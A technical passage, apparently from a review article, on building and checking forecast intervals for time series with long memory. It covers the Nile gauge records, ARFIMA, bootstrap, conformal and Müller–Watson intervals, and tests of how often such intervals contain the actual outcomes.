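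| Period | d, Beran | H | d, Whitcher and colleagues | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 years | 0.04 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Later years | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Whole record | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

In 1996, Beran and Norma Terrin used a test designed to detect changes in the memory parameter and concluded that the parameter itself had changed. Other statisticians showed in 1999 that the theory behind the test was wrong.

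Whitcher and colleagues looked for a change in variance instead. An ordinary test for constant variance is unreliable when the series has long memory. With 64 values and d = 0.4, it rejected 26% of the time when it should have rejected 5%. They therefore applied the test to wavelet coefficients, which in the simplest case are differences between the averages of neighbouring blocks. These coefficients are nearly uncorrelated even when the series has long memory, so the test works on them.

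They found that the variance of the differences had changed at scales of one and two years, but found no significant change at four and eight years. They dated the change to about 720, shortly after a new gauge for measuring the river came into use around 715. They inferred that d had stayed the same and that the earlier readings contained more short-term variation. The new gauge is a likely cause because the dates are so close, but the test had only 57 differences at the four-year scale and 28 at the eight-year scale, so it could easily have missed a change at those scales.

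Extra noise lowers an estimate of d. If d were 0.4 and independent reading errors had as much variance as the river's own fluctuations, the correlation between neighbouring years would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, the value expected for d = 0.25. With 100 values the standard error of d is about 0.08, so errors of this size would not easily explain an estimate of 0.04. The errors would have to be larger, or chance would have to account for the rest.

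The explanation matters for a forecast of the next century. Independent reading errors nearly cancel in a hundred-year total, so if the gauge is the cause, the forecaster should use H from the later years. The interval for the total is then about 58 times as wide as for one year. If the river's levels really were almost independent from year to year for a century, H can change, and a future century might resemble the first. The interval for the total would then be only 12 times as wide as for one year.

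Observers took the "minimum" readings around the end of June, although the river is usually lowest in April and May. The series therefore measures the level at a fixed time of year, and part of its variation may come from the timing of the flood.

### How significant is a trend?

Long memory can look like a trend as easily as a trend can look like long memory. Analysts usually fit a straight line and compare its slope with the slope's standard error, which depends on the autocorrelations they assume. Matalas and Sankarasubramanian (2003), in *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression*, calculated how much persistence inflates the variance of the slope in a stationary series. For fractional Gaussian noise, the standard error in a long record is larger than under independence by a factor of about

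√[3(1 − H)/(1 + H)] × n^(H − 0.5)

With 150 years of data and H = 0.8, the standard error of the slope is 2.6 times as large under long memory as under independence. If a slope is five standard errors from zero under independence, one at least that large would arise by chance in less than one in a million records. Under long memory, the same slope is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, and one at least as large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

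In 2005, the hydrologists Timothy Cohn and Harry Lins examined the significance of trends in temperature. They found in simulations with ARFIMA models that trend tests which ignore long memory greatly overstate significance, and they proposed a test that allows for it. The significance of the warming varied greatly with the dependence they assumed, although its size was not in dispute. They suggested that statistical significance may be meaningless for a poorly understood system. In 2006, Diego Rybski and colleagues also allowed for long memory but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether natural variability could explain the recent warming.

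Such tests are inconclusive partly because the warming itself raises the estimate of H, which makes the trend look less significant. Removing the trend before estimating H creates the opposite bias, and the temperature record alone cannot resolve this circularity.

### What the explanation does to a forecast

Suppose a series averaged 0 over the first 50 years of a record and 1 over the last 50, and the yearly values have a standard deviation of 1 within each half. If the years are independent, the difference between the two averages is five standard errors. Under fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.8, a difference at least this large has a probability of about 7%. The table gives forecasts of the average over the next 50 and 200 years, with 95% margins.

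| Explanation | Next 50 years | Next 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, independent years | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| One known shift, no more to come | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.3 |
| Shifts that keep recurring | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 1.0 ± 1.7 |
| Continuing linear trend | 2.0 ± 0.7 | 3.5 ± 1.2 |
| Long-range dependence, H = 0.8 | 0.65 ± 1.0 | 0.57 ± 0.9 |

For recurring shifts, the calculation assumes a 1% chance of a shift each year and shift sizes with a standard deviation of 1. The trend forecast extends the line through the averages of the record's two halves. The long-memory forecast combines those two averages using the best weights for an unknown mean, and corrects the standard deviation for its bias in a 100-year record.

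If the level is known to have shifted once, halfway through the record, the forecaster discards the first half and treats the remaining observations as independent. This gives a narrow interval, but it is justified only if there is a reason to expect no further shifts, for example if a one-time move of the gauge caused the shift. If the series instead has long memory, the recent high level will probably fade, so the forecast lies between the recent average and the average of the whole record.

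Over 50 years, recurring shifts and long memory give about equally wide intervals. Over 200 years, the margin for recurring shifts is nearly twice as large, because each shift is permanent and the level can drift without limit. If the level after each shift were instead drawn from around a fixed long-run mean, as in Klemes's model, the forecast would move back towards that mean and the interval would stop widening. We cannot tell from the data in this example which version is right, because they contain only one shift.

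The choice of explanation can matter more than the uncertainty within each explanation. The 50-year intervals for a single shift and for a trend barely overlap, and the 200-year intervals are far apart. Long memory gives a wide interval, but it does not cover a continuing trend, since its upper limit at 200 years is about 1.5 and the trend interval's lower limit is 2.3.

If shifts recur at unpredictable times, a long-memory model may still forecast well. *A source of long memory in volatility* compares forecasts of S&P 500 volatility. Models with breaks were the most accurate if the forecaster knew the future breaks. Without that knowledge, fractional models were the most accurate at horizons of ten days or more. Diebold and Inoue warned against calling long memory "spurious" whenever shifts could explain it, since long memory may be a convenient way to describe those shifts for prediction.

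A forecaster can also model long-range dependence and level shifts together. Varneskov and Perron (2011) add random level shifts to an ARFIMA model and estimate the two jointly, and a model by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson covers several kinds of persistence. These models still need enough data to tell the components apart. If the data are a century of annual values with one apparent shift, the width of the interval will depend largely on the assumed frequency and size of future shifts.

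## Methods for building the intervals

To build an interval for the next h values of a series, a forecaster needs to know how large the forecast error is likely to be, and can calculate this from a fitted model, simulate it, or measure it on past data. The choice of method makes little difference when the record is long and the horizon is short, but it matters a great deal when h is a large fraction of the record, because the record then contains very few independent periods of length h.

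### Fitting an ARFIMA model

The forecaster chooses the orders p and q, estimates d together with the other coefficients, and computes the weights ψ(k) on past shocks. For a single value h steps ahead, the error variance is the variance of a shock, s², times the sum of the first h squared weights. For a total, one first adds up the weights, c(j) = 1 + ψ(1) + … + ψ(j), and then squares them. The variance is

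s² [c(0)² + c(1)² + … + c(h − 1)²]

and for an average one divides this by h². With d = 0.3 and h = 3, the weights are 1, 0.3 and 0.195, so the running sums are 1, 1.3 and 1.495. Their squares add up to 4.92, which gives the three-step total a standard deviation of 2.22s, compared with 1.73s under independence.

The errors at different horizons share shocks, so they are correlated. Adding up the variances that software usually prints for the three single forecasts ignores this correlation and gives 1.79s at three steps. At a hundred steps, the same method gives about 11s, when the correct figure is 35s.

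The interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It assumes normal shocks and a correct model, and treats the estimated mean, d and s as exact. Ignoring the error in d is the most serious of these omissions when forecasting a total over a long horizon, because the effect of that error on the width grows with the horizon.

Franses, Bos and Ooms (2002), in *Inflation, forecast intervals and long memory regression models*, compared models of US inflation on data from 1984 to 1999. The most accurate forecasts came from a model with d = 1 and some explanatory variables, but its intervals were too wide several steps ahead. A model with a fractional d had more realistic intervals. In a working paper of the same name, Bos, Franses and Ooms (2001) also tried an ARMA model, which sets d = 0, and its forecasts were the least accurate.

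The intervals differ because the interval for inflation in a single future month widens faster with d = 1 than with a lower d. The evaluation covers only a single, calm sixteen-year period after the high inflation of the 1970s, so intervals based on earlier data could have looked too wide under almost any model. Still, the example shows that the model with the best forecasts may not have the best intervals.

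An ARFIMA model also needs a lot of data. Bhardwaj and Swanson (2003), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Usefulness of ARFIMA Models*, found that estimates of d were very stable with 5,000 or more observations but much noisier with 2,500 or fewer. They also compared ARFIMA forecasts with those of the best simpler model, using various transformations of the daily returns of five stock indices. ARFIMA was significantly more accurate in 13 of 45 comparisons one day ahead and in 21 of 45 one month ahead. It was rarely significantly more accurate on 215 macroeconomic series, which are much shorter.

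### Long autoregressions and a truncated past

An autoregression with many lags is a common substitute for a fractional model. It needs no estimate of d, because each coefficient is estimated freely from the data. In simulations by Vera-Valdés with 1,000 observations and d = 0.3, an autoregression with 50 lags did about as well as the fractional models at five and ten steps. A statistical procedure that discards models significantly worse than the best one retained the 50-lag model in 14% of the five-step comparisons and the simplest fractional model in 11%. At 300 steps, it retained the 50-lag model in 12% and the simplest fractional model in 32%.

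Vera-Valdés found the same pattern in the volatility of the S&P 500 index. For forecasts made at the end of 2014, short-memory models were the most accurate up to 22 trading days ahead, and a fractional model was the most accurate from 66 days to a year. This is only one forecast date, so it illustrates the simulation results more than it confirms them. The heterogeneous autoregressive model is a useful compromise. It has only three coefficients, one each for the latest value, the average of the last five values and the average of the last 22. In the simulations it generally forecast better at long horizons than an autoregression with a separate coefficient for each of the 22 lags.

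An autoregression has short-range dependence however many lags it has, so its interval for the total over h steps eventually widens only with the square root of h. Adding lags delays the point at which the interval becomes too narrow. By a rough calculation for a long-memory series with d = 0.3, the best autoregression with 50 lags gives about the right width for a 300-step total and is about a quarter too narrow at 1,000 steps. With 22 lags, it is about 15% too narrow at 300 steps and 40% at 1,000. With a single lag, the interval is already only about half as wide as it should be at 100 steps. A long autoregression is adequate for horizons up to a few times its number of lags, if the record is long enough to estimate all the coefficients.

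One can also keep the long-memory model but feed it only the recent past. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, works out the cost as part of a study of sequence models, the neural networks that predict the next item in a sequence. Suppose the series is ARFIMA(0, d, 0), the forecaster knows d, and the weights are the best ones for the last L values. The variance of the one-step error is then larger than with the whole past by a fraction of about

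d²/L

With d = 0.3, keeping ten values raises the variance by 0.9% and widens the interval by less than 0.5%. With fifty values, both increases are negligible.

Song also asks how many running averages with geometrically declining weights are needed to approximate power-law memory. The approximation error shrinks like e^(−c√r), where r is the number of averages and c is a constant, so a modest number is enough for most purposes. This helps explain why the heterogeneous autoregressive model does well with only three averages, although its averages are simpler.

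The d²/L result applies to forecasts one step ahead. For a hundred-step total with H = 0.8, a forecaster who keeps only the last ten values needs an interval about 11% wider than one who knows the whole past, because the slow swings that matter over a hundred steps hardly show in ten. The extra width is moderate, and smaller than the likely error from misjudging d.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval replaces the normal distribution and the assumption of known coefficients with simulation. Luisa Bisaglia and Matteo Grigoletto adapted the method to ARFIMA models in 2001. Franco, Lana and Reisen (2021), in *Prediction Intervals in the ARFIMA Model Using Bootstrap*, compare their version with a simpler one. Both start in the same way:

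1. Fit an ARFIMA model to the record and compute its residuals.
2. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, and run them through the fitted model to make an artificial series as long as the record. Because the model uses the whole past, the simulation starts well before the first value that one keeps.
3. Estimate all the coefficients again from the artificial series.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 999.

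The simpler version uses each set of new coefficients to simulate one possible future from the actual record and newly drawn residuals. The interval runs between two percentiles of these futures. In Bisaglia and Grigoletto's version, each artificial series runs h steps longer than the record. The method forecasts the final value of each series with the new coefficients and divides the forecast error by its estimated standard deviation. The percentiles of these scaled errors replace −1.96 and 1.96 in the ordinary interval.

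The spread of the new coefficients accounts for estimation error in the interval, and using the residuals makes the interval reflect the actual distribution of the shocks. If large positive shocks are more common than large negative ones, the interval extends further above the forecast than below it.

Franco and colleagues tested 95% intervals on simulated records of 100 values with d = 0.3, forecasting one and ten steps ahead. With normal shocks and no short-run coefficients, the bootstrap intervals were at least as good as the standard one. When the model also had two short-run coefficients, the standard interval's coverage was too low, and the bootstrap intervals came closer to 95%. With strongly skewed shocks, the standard interval still covered nearly 95% in one case, but far more of its misses fell on one side than the other. The two bootstrap versions had similar coverage, but the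 one with scaled errors was usually narrower, which makes it the better choice.

A model fitted to the average annual temperature of New York from 1886 to 2001 had an estimated d of 0.37, which may partly reflect a warming trend. A test did not detect remaining correlation in the residuals, but they were clearly not normal. The bootstrap intervals for the next ten years were somewhat wider than the standard interval.

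The sieve bootstrap does not need p and q. *Obtaining Prediction Intervals for Farima Processes Using the Sieve Bootstrap* describes how it resamples the residuals of a finite autoregression instead of those of an ARFIMA model. Rupasinghe and Samaranayake, in *Asymptotic Properties of Sieve Bootstrap Prediction Intervals For Farima Processes*, prove that the estimated distribution of future values approaches the true distribution as the record grows, if the number of lags grows too. With a record of fixed length, however, the artificial series come from an ordinary autoregression, so their totals vary too little once the horizon is many times longer than the longest lag.

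These simulations cannot correct a bad estimate of d. If the true value is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.2, every artificial series has a d of 0.2, and the new estimates scatter around 0.2. The method also treats the residuals as independent. If the model has missed weak correlation at long lags, which residual checks rarely detect, shuffling the residuals destroys that correlation.

The intervals above are for single values. For a total, the forecaster simulates every step up to the horizon and sums each path. In *Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series*, Marek Chudý, Sayar Karmakar and Wei Biao Wu do this for averages, and also try fitting the model directly to the series of past h-step averages. To save time, they resample only the shocks and keep the estimated coefficients fixed. Earlier work had found that keeping them fixed makes little difference in models of changing volatility.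 It is riskier for a long total, where uncertainty about d can account for much of the interval's width.

### Percentiles of past averages

A forecaster can also build an interval without a model. Zhou Zhou, Zhiwei Xu and Wei Biao Wu proposed such a method in 2010 for the average of the next h values. The forecaster averages every run of h consecutive values in the record and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of these averages as the limits of a 90% interval. A record of 100 years contains 91 ten-year averages, so the limits lie near the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest.

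Building the interval from past averages requires a stationary series, but not normally distributed values or an estimate of the Hurst exponent H. The method is attractive because those averages already reflect long memory. However, it ignores what the latest values imply about the next average. This matters little over a long horizon when dependence is short-range, but under long memory, using past values to predict the next average would narrow the interval.

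Its main weakness appears when the horizon is long relative to the record. Suppose that the record is twice as long as the horizon, n = 2h, and that the values are independent with variance s². The next average differs from the record's mean with variance

s²(1/h + 1/n) = 3s²/n

An average inside the record differs from that mean with variance

s²(1/h − 1/n) = s²/n

because its own values are part of the mean. The past deviations are therefore only 58% as large, on average, as the error that the interval has to cover. With H = 0.8 they are about half as large. As h approaches n, the width shrinks to zero, since the only average left is the mean itself. The percentiles are also unreliable, because neighbouring averages share all but one of their values and a record of this length contains only two that do not overlap.

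Chudý, Karmakar and Wu adjusted the method for records of a few hundred values. They build many artificial series by joining blocks of the record, each block with a random starting point and length, and take one h-step average from each series. The interval limits are percentiles of these averages, smoothed to depend less on individual values. In simulations, this raised coverage considerably, but coverage stayed far below the nominal level under long memory.

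Resampling in blocks probably makes long-horizon intervals too narrow, because it preserves the correlation within each block but leaves values in different blocks nearly independent. By a rough calculation with H = 0.8, if the blocks are on average a tenth as long as the horizon, the h-step averages of the artificial series vary only about 60% as much as they should. Longer blocks would keep more of the dependence but leave fewer distinct blocks to join.

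For short-range dependence, Zhou, Xu and Wu also proposed an interval equal to the mean plus or minus σ/√h times a multiplier from the normal distribution. Here σ is the long-run standard deviation, which includes the effect of the autocorrelations. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu estimate σ from the sums of separate blocks and allow for error in the estimate by using a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. Under long memory σ is infinite, so any estimate of it depends mainly on the block length.

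### Twelve slow averages

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, use a model, but only for the slow movements of the series. Their target is the average over the next h periods. They reduce the record to its mean and twelve weighted averages,

X(j) = (√2/n) Σ x(t) cos[πj(t − ½)/n], for j = 1, …, 12

The weights in X(1) fall from positive to negative across the record, so X(1) measures the difference between early and late values. The weights in X(2) complete one full cycle, and those in X(12) complete six. In the 68 years of US data from 1947 to 2014, the shortest cycle lasts about eleven years. Faster movements, such as a single recession, have almost no effect on the result.

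Discarding so much data has two advantages. Each X(j) averages many observations, so it is approximately normal even if the quarterly values are not. The forecaster also needs to model only the slow cycles, not the short-run correlations that bias estimates of d.

The first step is to find the interval for a given d. The value of d determines how the twelve averages vary together with the future average, apart from an unknown scale, which one estimates from the twelve averages themselves. The future average then has a Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. For d = 0, the interval is

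mean ± t × σ √(1/n + 1/h)

where σ² is now n/12 times the sum of the squared X(j), and t is 1.78 for a 90% interval, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. This is the classical formula with an allowance for short-range dependence. For growth in US GDP per person, σ is about 2.6 percentage points. With n = 68 and h = 25, the margin is 1.78 × 2.6 × 0.234, or 1.1 points.

The second step accounts for uncertainty about d. Müller and Watson start by treating every value between −0.4 and 1 as equally likely. They then average the t distributions for these values, weighting each in proportion to how well its value of d fits the twelve averages. The Bayesian forecasts of river flow described earlier treat H in a similar way, but they rely on a model of the whole record.

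Twelve numbers are too few to estimate d precisely. A local Whittle estimate from the six lowest periodogram frequencies, which cover about the same cycles, would have a standard error of about 0.2. For inflation, d = 0.65 fits best, about ten times as well as d = 0. For GDP growth, any value from −0.4 to 0.2 fits reasonably well, while values above 0.6 fit at least twenty times worse than d = 0.

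A higher d also moves the centre of the interval towards recent values. Inflation was low at the end of the record, so averaging over d extends the inflation interval mostly downwards.

In the third step, they enlarge the interval. A Bayesian 90% interval has 90% coverage on average over the assumed values of d, but not for each of them, and for the least favourable d the coverage is only 81%. The fractional model may also be wrong. Müller and Watson therefore consider a larger family of models, in which the spectrum at low frequencies is proportional to

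1/(ω² + c²)^d + b²

where ω is the frequency multiplied by the length of the record. With b = c = 0 this is ordinary fractional memory. A positive b adds short-memory noise, which hides the slow movements. A positive c makes the slow movements eventually return to a mean. If d = 1 and c = 0, the series is noise around a wandering level, as it would be with frequent small level shifts. If d = 1 and b = 0, it is an AR(1) with a coefficient close to 1.

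The final interval contains the Bayesian one and has at least 90% coverage for every d between −0.4 and 1 and all positive b and c. Of the many sets with this property, it is the shortest on a weighted average over d. A computer finds it by searching for the mixture of parameter values that is hardest to cover. This mixture consists mostly of cases where noise hides a slowly wandering level, so the record looks much more stable than the future will be. If the interval protected against every d but not against different values of b and c, coverage could still fall to 84% in such cases.

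The table gives their intervals for annual averages from 2014 to 2039, in percent.

| Series and nominal coverage | Short-range dependence | Unknown d | After enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 67% | 2.3 to 4.8 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 0.3 to 4.8 |
| Inflation, 90% | 1.4 to 5.7 | −1.8 to 6.5 | −2.6 to 6.8 |
| GDP per person, 67% | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| GDP per person, 90% | 0.9 to 3.0 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 |

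For inflation, allowing for an unknown d nearly doubles the width of the 90% interval. At the interval's limits, prices in 2039 would be more than a third lower than in 2014 or about five times as high. For GDP, allowing for an unknown d makes little difference, but the enlargement moves the lower limit of the 90% interval from slow growth to a slight decline over 25 years. The 67% interval hardly changes.

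As the horizon grows from 10 to 75 years, the 90% Bayesian interval for average inflation widens from 7.2 to 11 points, while the interval for average GDP growth narrows from 3.4 to 1.8 points. The inflation interval widens because d is above 0.5, so even a long average does not settle around a fixed value. After enlargement, the 75-year interval for GDP growth is 4.1 points wide, so the apparent gain in precision from averaging over a longer period depends on trusting the fractional model.

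At 75 years, the 80% Bayesian interval for GDP growth is 1.3% to 2.5%, almost the same as one the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published in 2005. Müller and Watson attribute the match to two errors in the CBO's method that happen to cancel. The CBO treated estimated parameters as exact, which makes an interval too narrow. It also assumed short-range dependence, which makes the interval too wide because the data are consistent with some tendency for growth to reverse.

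Choosing the number of averages involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of frequencies in an estimate of d. With six averages instead of twelve, the enlarged 25-year interval for inflation is −3.3% to 7.2%, and with 24 it is −2.5% to 6.2%. For GDP, the lower limit rises from −0.8% to zero. With twelve averages and data going back to the early twentieth century, the enlarged interval for inflation is −2.3% to 7.8%, slightly wider than with the post-war data.

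Müller and Watson cite Japan, where ten-year average inflation was below zero from 2003 to 2013, in response to the possible objection that 25 years of falling prices is hardly plausible in a country whose central bank aims to prevent it. They also compare their ten-year forecast with the prices of financial contracts that pay out according to inflation. In 2011 these prices implied a probability of about 15% for average deflation and 30% for average inflation above 4%, compared with 11% and 28% in the Bayesian distribution. The comparison is reassuring about the ten-year forecast, but such prices also reflect what investors will pay for protection, and they provide no evidence about the 25-year forecast.

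The method is limited, as the objection implies, because it uses only past values of the series. A forecaster with good reason to think policy has permanently changed would want a narrower interval. The method also assumes that growth rates have no deterministic trend, and it does not allow for a large, lasting change in volatility, such as the fall in the variability of US growth after the Second World War.

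### Conformal intervals

A split conformal interval takes its width from errors on data that were not used to fit the model. The forecaster fits any forecasting method to the first part of the record, uses it to forecast the m observations in the next part, and sorts the absolute errors. For a 90% interval, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is 0.9(m + 1) rounded up. With 99 held-out errors, k is 90. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus this margin. Some versions fit a lower and an upper limit and move both by an amount set in the same way, so the width can vary with circumstances.

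If the held-out observations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, the interval contains the new one at least 90% of the time on average, even if the forecasting model is poor. Successive values of a correlated series are not exchangeable. If forecast errors were unusually small in the held-out years, for example, the margin will be too small for later years.

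*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) proves that split conformal regression can work for a stationary series with long memory. As the training and calibration parts of the record both grow, the interval's coverage approaches its nominal level and its length approaches that of an ideal interval computed from the true distribution. Most earlier guarantees required dependence to die out in a way that rules out long memory.

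They give exact rates for a normal series with an unknown mean, where the forecast is an average of the first part. The typical error of that average shrinks like n^(d − 0.5), as for any sample mean under long memory. The error in the interval's length shrinks faster. If both parts have n values, it shrinks like n^(2d − 1) when d is above 0.25 and like n^(−0.5), the same rate as for independent values, when d is below 0.25.

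| d | H | Error of the centre | More data needed to halve it | Error of the length | More data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | n^(−0.4) | 5.7 times | n^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | n^(−0.2) | 32 times | n^(−0.4) | 5.7 times |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | n^(−0.1) | 1,024 times | n^(−0.2) | 32 times |

The length converges faster for two reasons. First, it depends only on the sizes of the deviations, which have weaker memory, as squared forecast errors do. Second, a small error in the centre increases some absolute errors and decreases others, and to a first approximation these changes cancel, leaving an effect proportional to the square of the error in the centre.

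This extra length remains however many errors one holds out. For a 90% interval around a series with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 1.64 times the mean squared error of the centre. With 100 fitted values and H = 0.8, it is about 8% of the ideal length. An ordinary interval for a single value needs the same widening when the mean is estimated, so the conformal method provides it without an estimate of H.

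Simulations with up to 4,096 values in each part followed these rates for d of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. But the faster rate depends on symmetric shocks. When Zhai and colleagues used strongly skewed shocks, the length settled more slowly for d of 0.1 and 0.25.

These results are less useful for the long totals that long-range dependence affects most. The theory applies to any fixed number of steps ahead, but it requires many held-out errors at that horizon. By the ranking rule, a 90% interval needs at least nine. For a 25-year total, nine non-overlapping errors require 225 years of data beyond those used to fit the model. Overlapping totals would provide more errors but little more information, as with the percentiles of past averages.

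Recent applications already reach horizons where this is a concern. In *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory*, Besher, Panja and colleagues (2025) combine an ARFIMA model with a small neural network to forecast the currencies of Brazil, Russia, India and China up to 48 months ahead, and put conformal intervals around the forecasts. Their data run from January 1997 to October 2023, long enough for only six separate 48-month periods.

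Forecasters can get more errors by pooling them across series, as Farmer and Lafond did for the costs of 53 technologies. The errors must be comparable after scaling, and the series should not all depend on the same shocks. Pooling is less suitable for long-run growth in different countries, for instance, because countries share many shocks.

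## How well the intervals cover, and how to judge it

Forecasters can check coverage only by comparing many intervals with the actual outcomes, and few records contain many separate 25-year or 50-year periods. Researchers have therefore simulated the outcomes, used daily data with horizons of half a year, or pooled annual records from many countries. In most of these tests, the intervals contained fewer outcomes than they should have.

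### Simulated records

*Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series* tests intervals built from the percentiles of past averages in a simulation of 10,000 trials. Each trial starts with a record of 260 values with H = 0.7, and the intervals are meant to cover the average of the next 20 to 130 values 90% of the time. The adjusted version of the method resamples blocks of the record. The table also gives results for an AR(1) with φ = 0.6 for comparison.

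| Horizon | H = 0.7, original | H = 0.7, adjusted | AR(1), original | AR(1), adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 81% | 85% | 86% |
| 40 | 72% | 73% | 79% | 84% |
| 90 | 51% | 63% | 62% | 80% |
| 130 | 37% | 58% | 48% | 78% |

Long memory explains only part of the low coverage. At 130 steps, half the length of the record, the original method covers only 48% of outcomes even under short-range dependence, because the record contains so few separate averages of that length. Resampling corrects most of this shortfall, raising coverage to 78%. Under long memory, it raises coverage from 37% to only 58%, because joining blocks at random breaks the dependence between them. The original intervals under long memory are only 29% as wide as the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated averages, and the resampled intervals are 48% as wide.

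Zhou, Xu and Wu tested the original method on records of 6,000 values with a horizon of 168, which is less than 3% of the record. This weakness hardly shows when the horizon is that short relative to the record. The table's last row shows the situation of an economist who has 70 years of data and a 35-year horizon.

Müller and Watson simulated a different danger, a change in the series itself. They generated 65 years of data and forecast the average over the next 32 years or so, again with a nominal coverage of 90%. In one experiment, modelled on US labour productivity growth, the level shifted about once a decade or about once in the whole record. Their Bayesian intervals for an unknown d covered 85% to 93% of outcomes, depending on the frequency and size of the shifts, and their enlarged intervals covered 90% to 94%. In another, modelled on US inflation, the volatility of the shocks jumped.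 The Bayesian intervals then covered only 73% to 79% of outcomes, and the enlarged ones 79% to 87%. The enlargement therefore protects well against realistically sized level shifts, but less well against lasting changes in volatility.

### Half-year forecasts from daily data

The difficulty here arises when the forecast horizon is long relative to the record. One year of daily prices contains about as many values as 65 years of quarterly data, so Müller and Watson used daily financial data to imitate long-run economic forecasts. They used 260 trading days to forecast the average over the next 130, then moved forward a day and repeated this to the end of the data. The table gives the realized coverage of their nominal 90% intervals.

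| Series | Short-range dependence | Unknown d | After enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, 1926–2014 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Squared S&P 500 returns | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate, 1954–2014 | 24% | 73% | 85% |

Assuming short-range dependence did little harm for stock returns, which have almost no memory, but a great deal for the Treasury bill rate, which is highly persistent. The bill rate wanders almost like a random walk, so an interval centred on the past year's average is in the wrong place as well as too narrow, and the 24% is therefore not evidence of stationary long memory. For squared returns, a standard example of fractional memory, allowing for an unknown d gained 15 percentage points.

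The bill-rate test includes 15,007 forecasts, but they span only 115 non-overlapping half-years. If 115 outcomes were independent, the realized coverage of perfect 90% intervals would have a standard error of about 3 points. Coverage of 73% would then be far too low to explain by chance, but chance could explain 85%.

Chudý, Karmakar and Wu repeated the test with almost the same bill rates, extended to August 2015 and using only non-overlapping periods. The short-range intervals covered 25% and the Bayesian ones 72%, close to the original figures. But the enlarged intervals also covered only 72%, compared with 85% in the original test. Eight more months of data cannot explain the drop. The two teams may have computed the enlargement differently, or the original figure may have depended on including the overlapping periods. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the benefit of allowing for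 an unknown d is much better established than the added benefit of the enlargement.

The repeated test also included ARFIMA models with changing volatility, refitted to each 260-day sample. For squared returns, their nominal 90% intervals for the 130-day average covered between 14% and 52% of outcomes, depending on the method of construction. The enlarged intervals of Müller and Watson covered 86%, and the adjusted percentile method covered 87%. The percentile method had an advantage because its users set d to 0.5 in advance, based on earlier research, instead of estimating it from one year of data. A long-memory model therefore does not guarantee adequate coverage when the record is short and the forecaster treats the estimated coefficients as exact.

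### A century and a half of economic data

Lunsford and West ran the most direct test of long economic forecasts. They collected annual data on ten variables in up to 18 countries, 136 series in all, most running from the 1870s to 2020. Starting with the first 48 years, they forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year at a time. They chose a nominal coverage of 68% because such records contain too few tail outcomes to test a 90% interval. They ran each test twice, once with all past data and once with only the latest 48 years.

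The table gives the median coverage for the 92 series they considered plausibly stationary, such as inflation and growth in output per person. The second and fourth rows use two of Müller and Watson's methods, without the enlargement.

| Method | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Short-range dependence, slow averages | 64% | 58% | 49% |
| First-order autoregression | 70% | 66% | 54% |
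| Unknown d | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |

Assuming independence makes the intervals much too narrow, increasingly so at longer horizons. At 50 years, a method that allows only for short-range dependence raises coverage from 27% to 49%, which is most of the improvement. Allowing for an unknown d adds another 9 points.

The autoregression does nearly as well as the method with an unknown d, so there seems to be little need for long memory in forecasts up to 25 years ahead from records like these. The test is much weaker evidence about whether the series have long memory, because the two models often imply similar intervals over these horizons. For inflation, the median estimates were φ = 0.62 and d = 0.2. By the formulas for known parameters, the interval for a 25-year average is 1.98 times as wide under the autoregression as under independence, and 1.90 times as wide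 under fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.7. At 50 years the factors are 2.02 and 2.19.

Many of the series also had little long memory. The median estimate of d was −0.2 for output growth and zero for productivity growth and stock returns, and these three variables account for half of the 92 series. A sharper test would use only series with a clearly positive d, and horizons long enough for the two models to give different intervals.

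To weigh coverage against width, Lunsford and West used the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each miss. For a 68% interval, the penalty is 6.25 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, and a lower score is better. At 50 years, the median interval with an unknown d was 1.82 times as wide as the one assuming independence, and its median score was 4% worse. The autoregression's interval was 1.62 times as wide and scored 1% worse. The better coverage therefore nearly offset the extra width but did not improve the score. One likely reason is that many outcomes fell far outside all the intervals, so widening them moderately removed only a small part of the penalty.

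None of these methods worked for every variable. For the 44 series that were plausibly non-stationary, such as interest rates and real exchange rates, the median coverage at 50 years was 4% under independence, 31% for the autoregression and 33% with an unknown d. The random walk had the best coverage of these series, with 78% at 50 years and 70% at 10 years. But for the stationary series, its 50-year intervals were typically 24 times as wide as those assuming independence. The forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether a series has a stable mean, which is hard to tell from 48 years of data.

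The 50-year results are weak evidence about any method's true coverage. A typical series provides 53 forecasts at this horizon, but at most two that do not overlap, such as those for 1919–1968 and 1971–2020. If those two outcomes were independent, intervals with a true coverage of 68% would contain both 46% of the time and neither 10% of the time. When d was unknown, coverage was 32% or less for a quarter of the stationary series and 81% or more for another quarter, but much of this spread could be due to chance.

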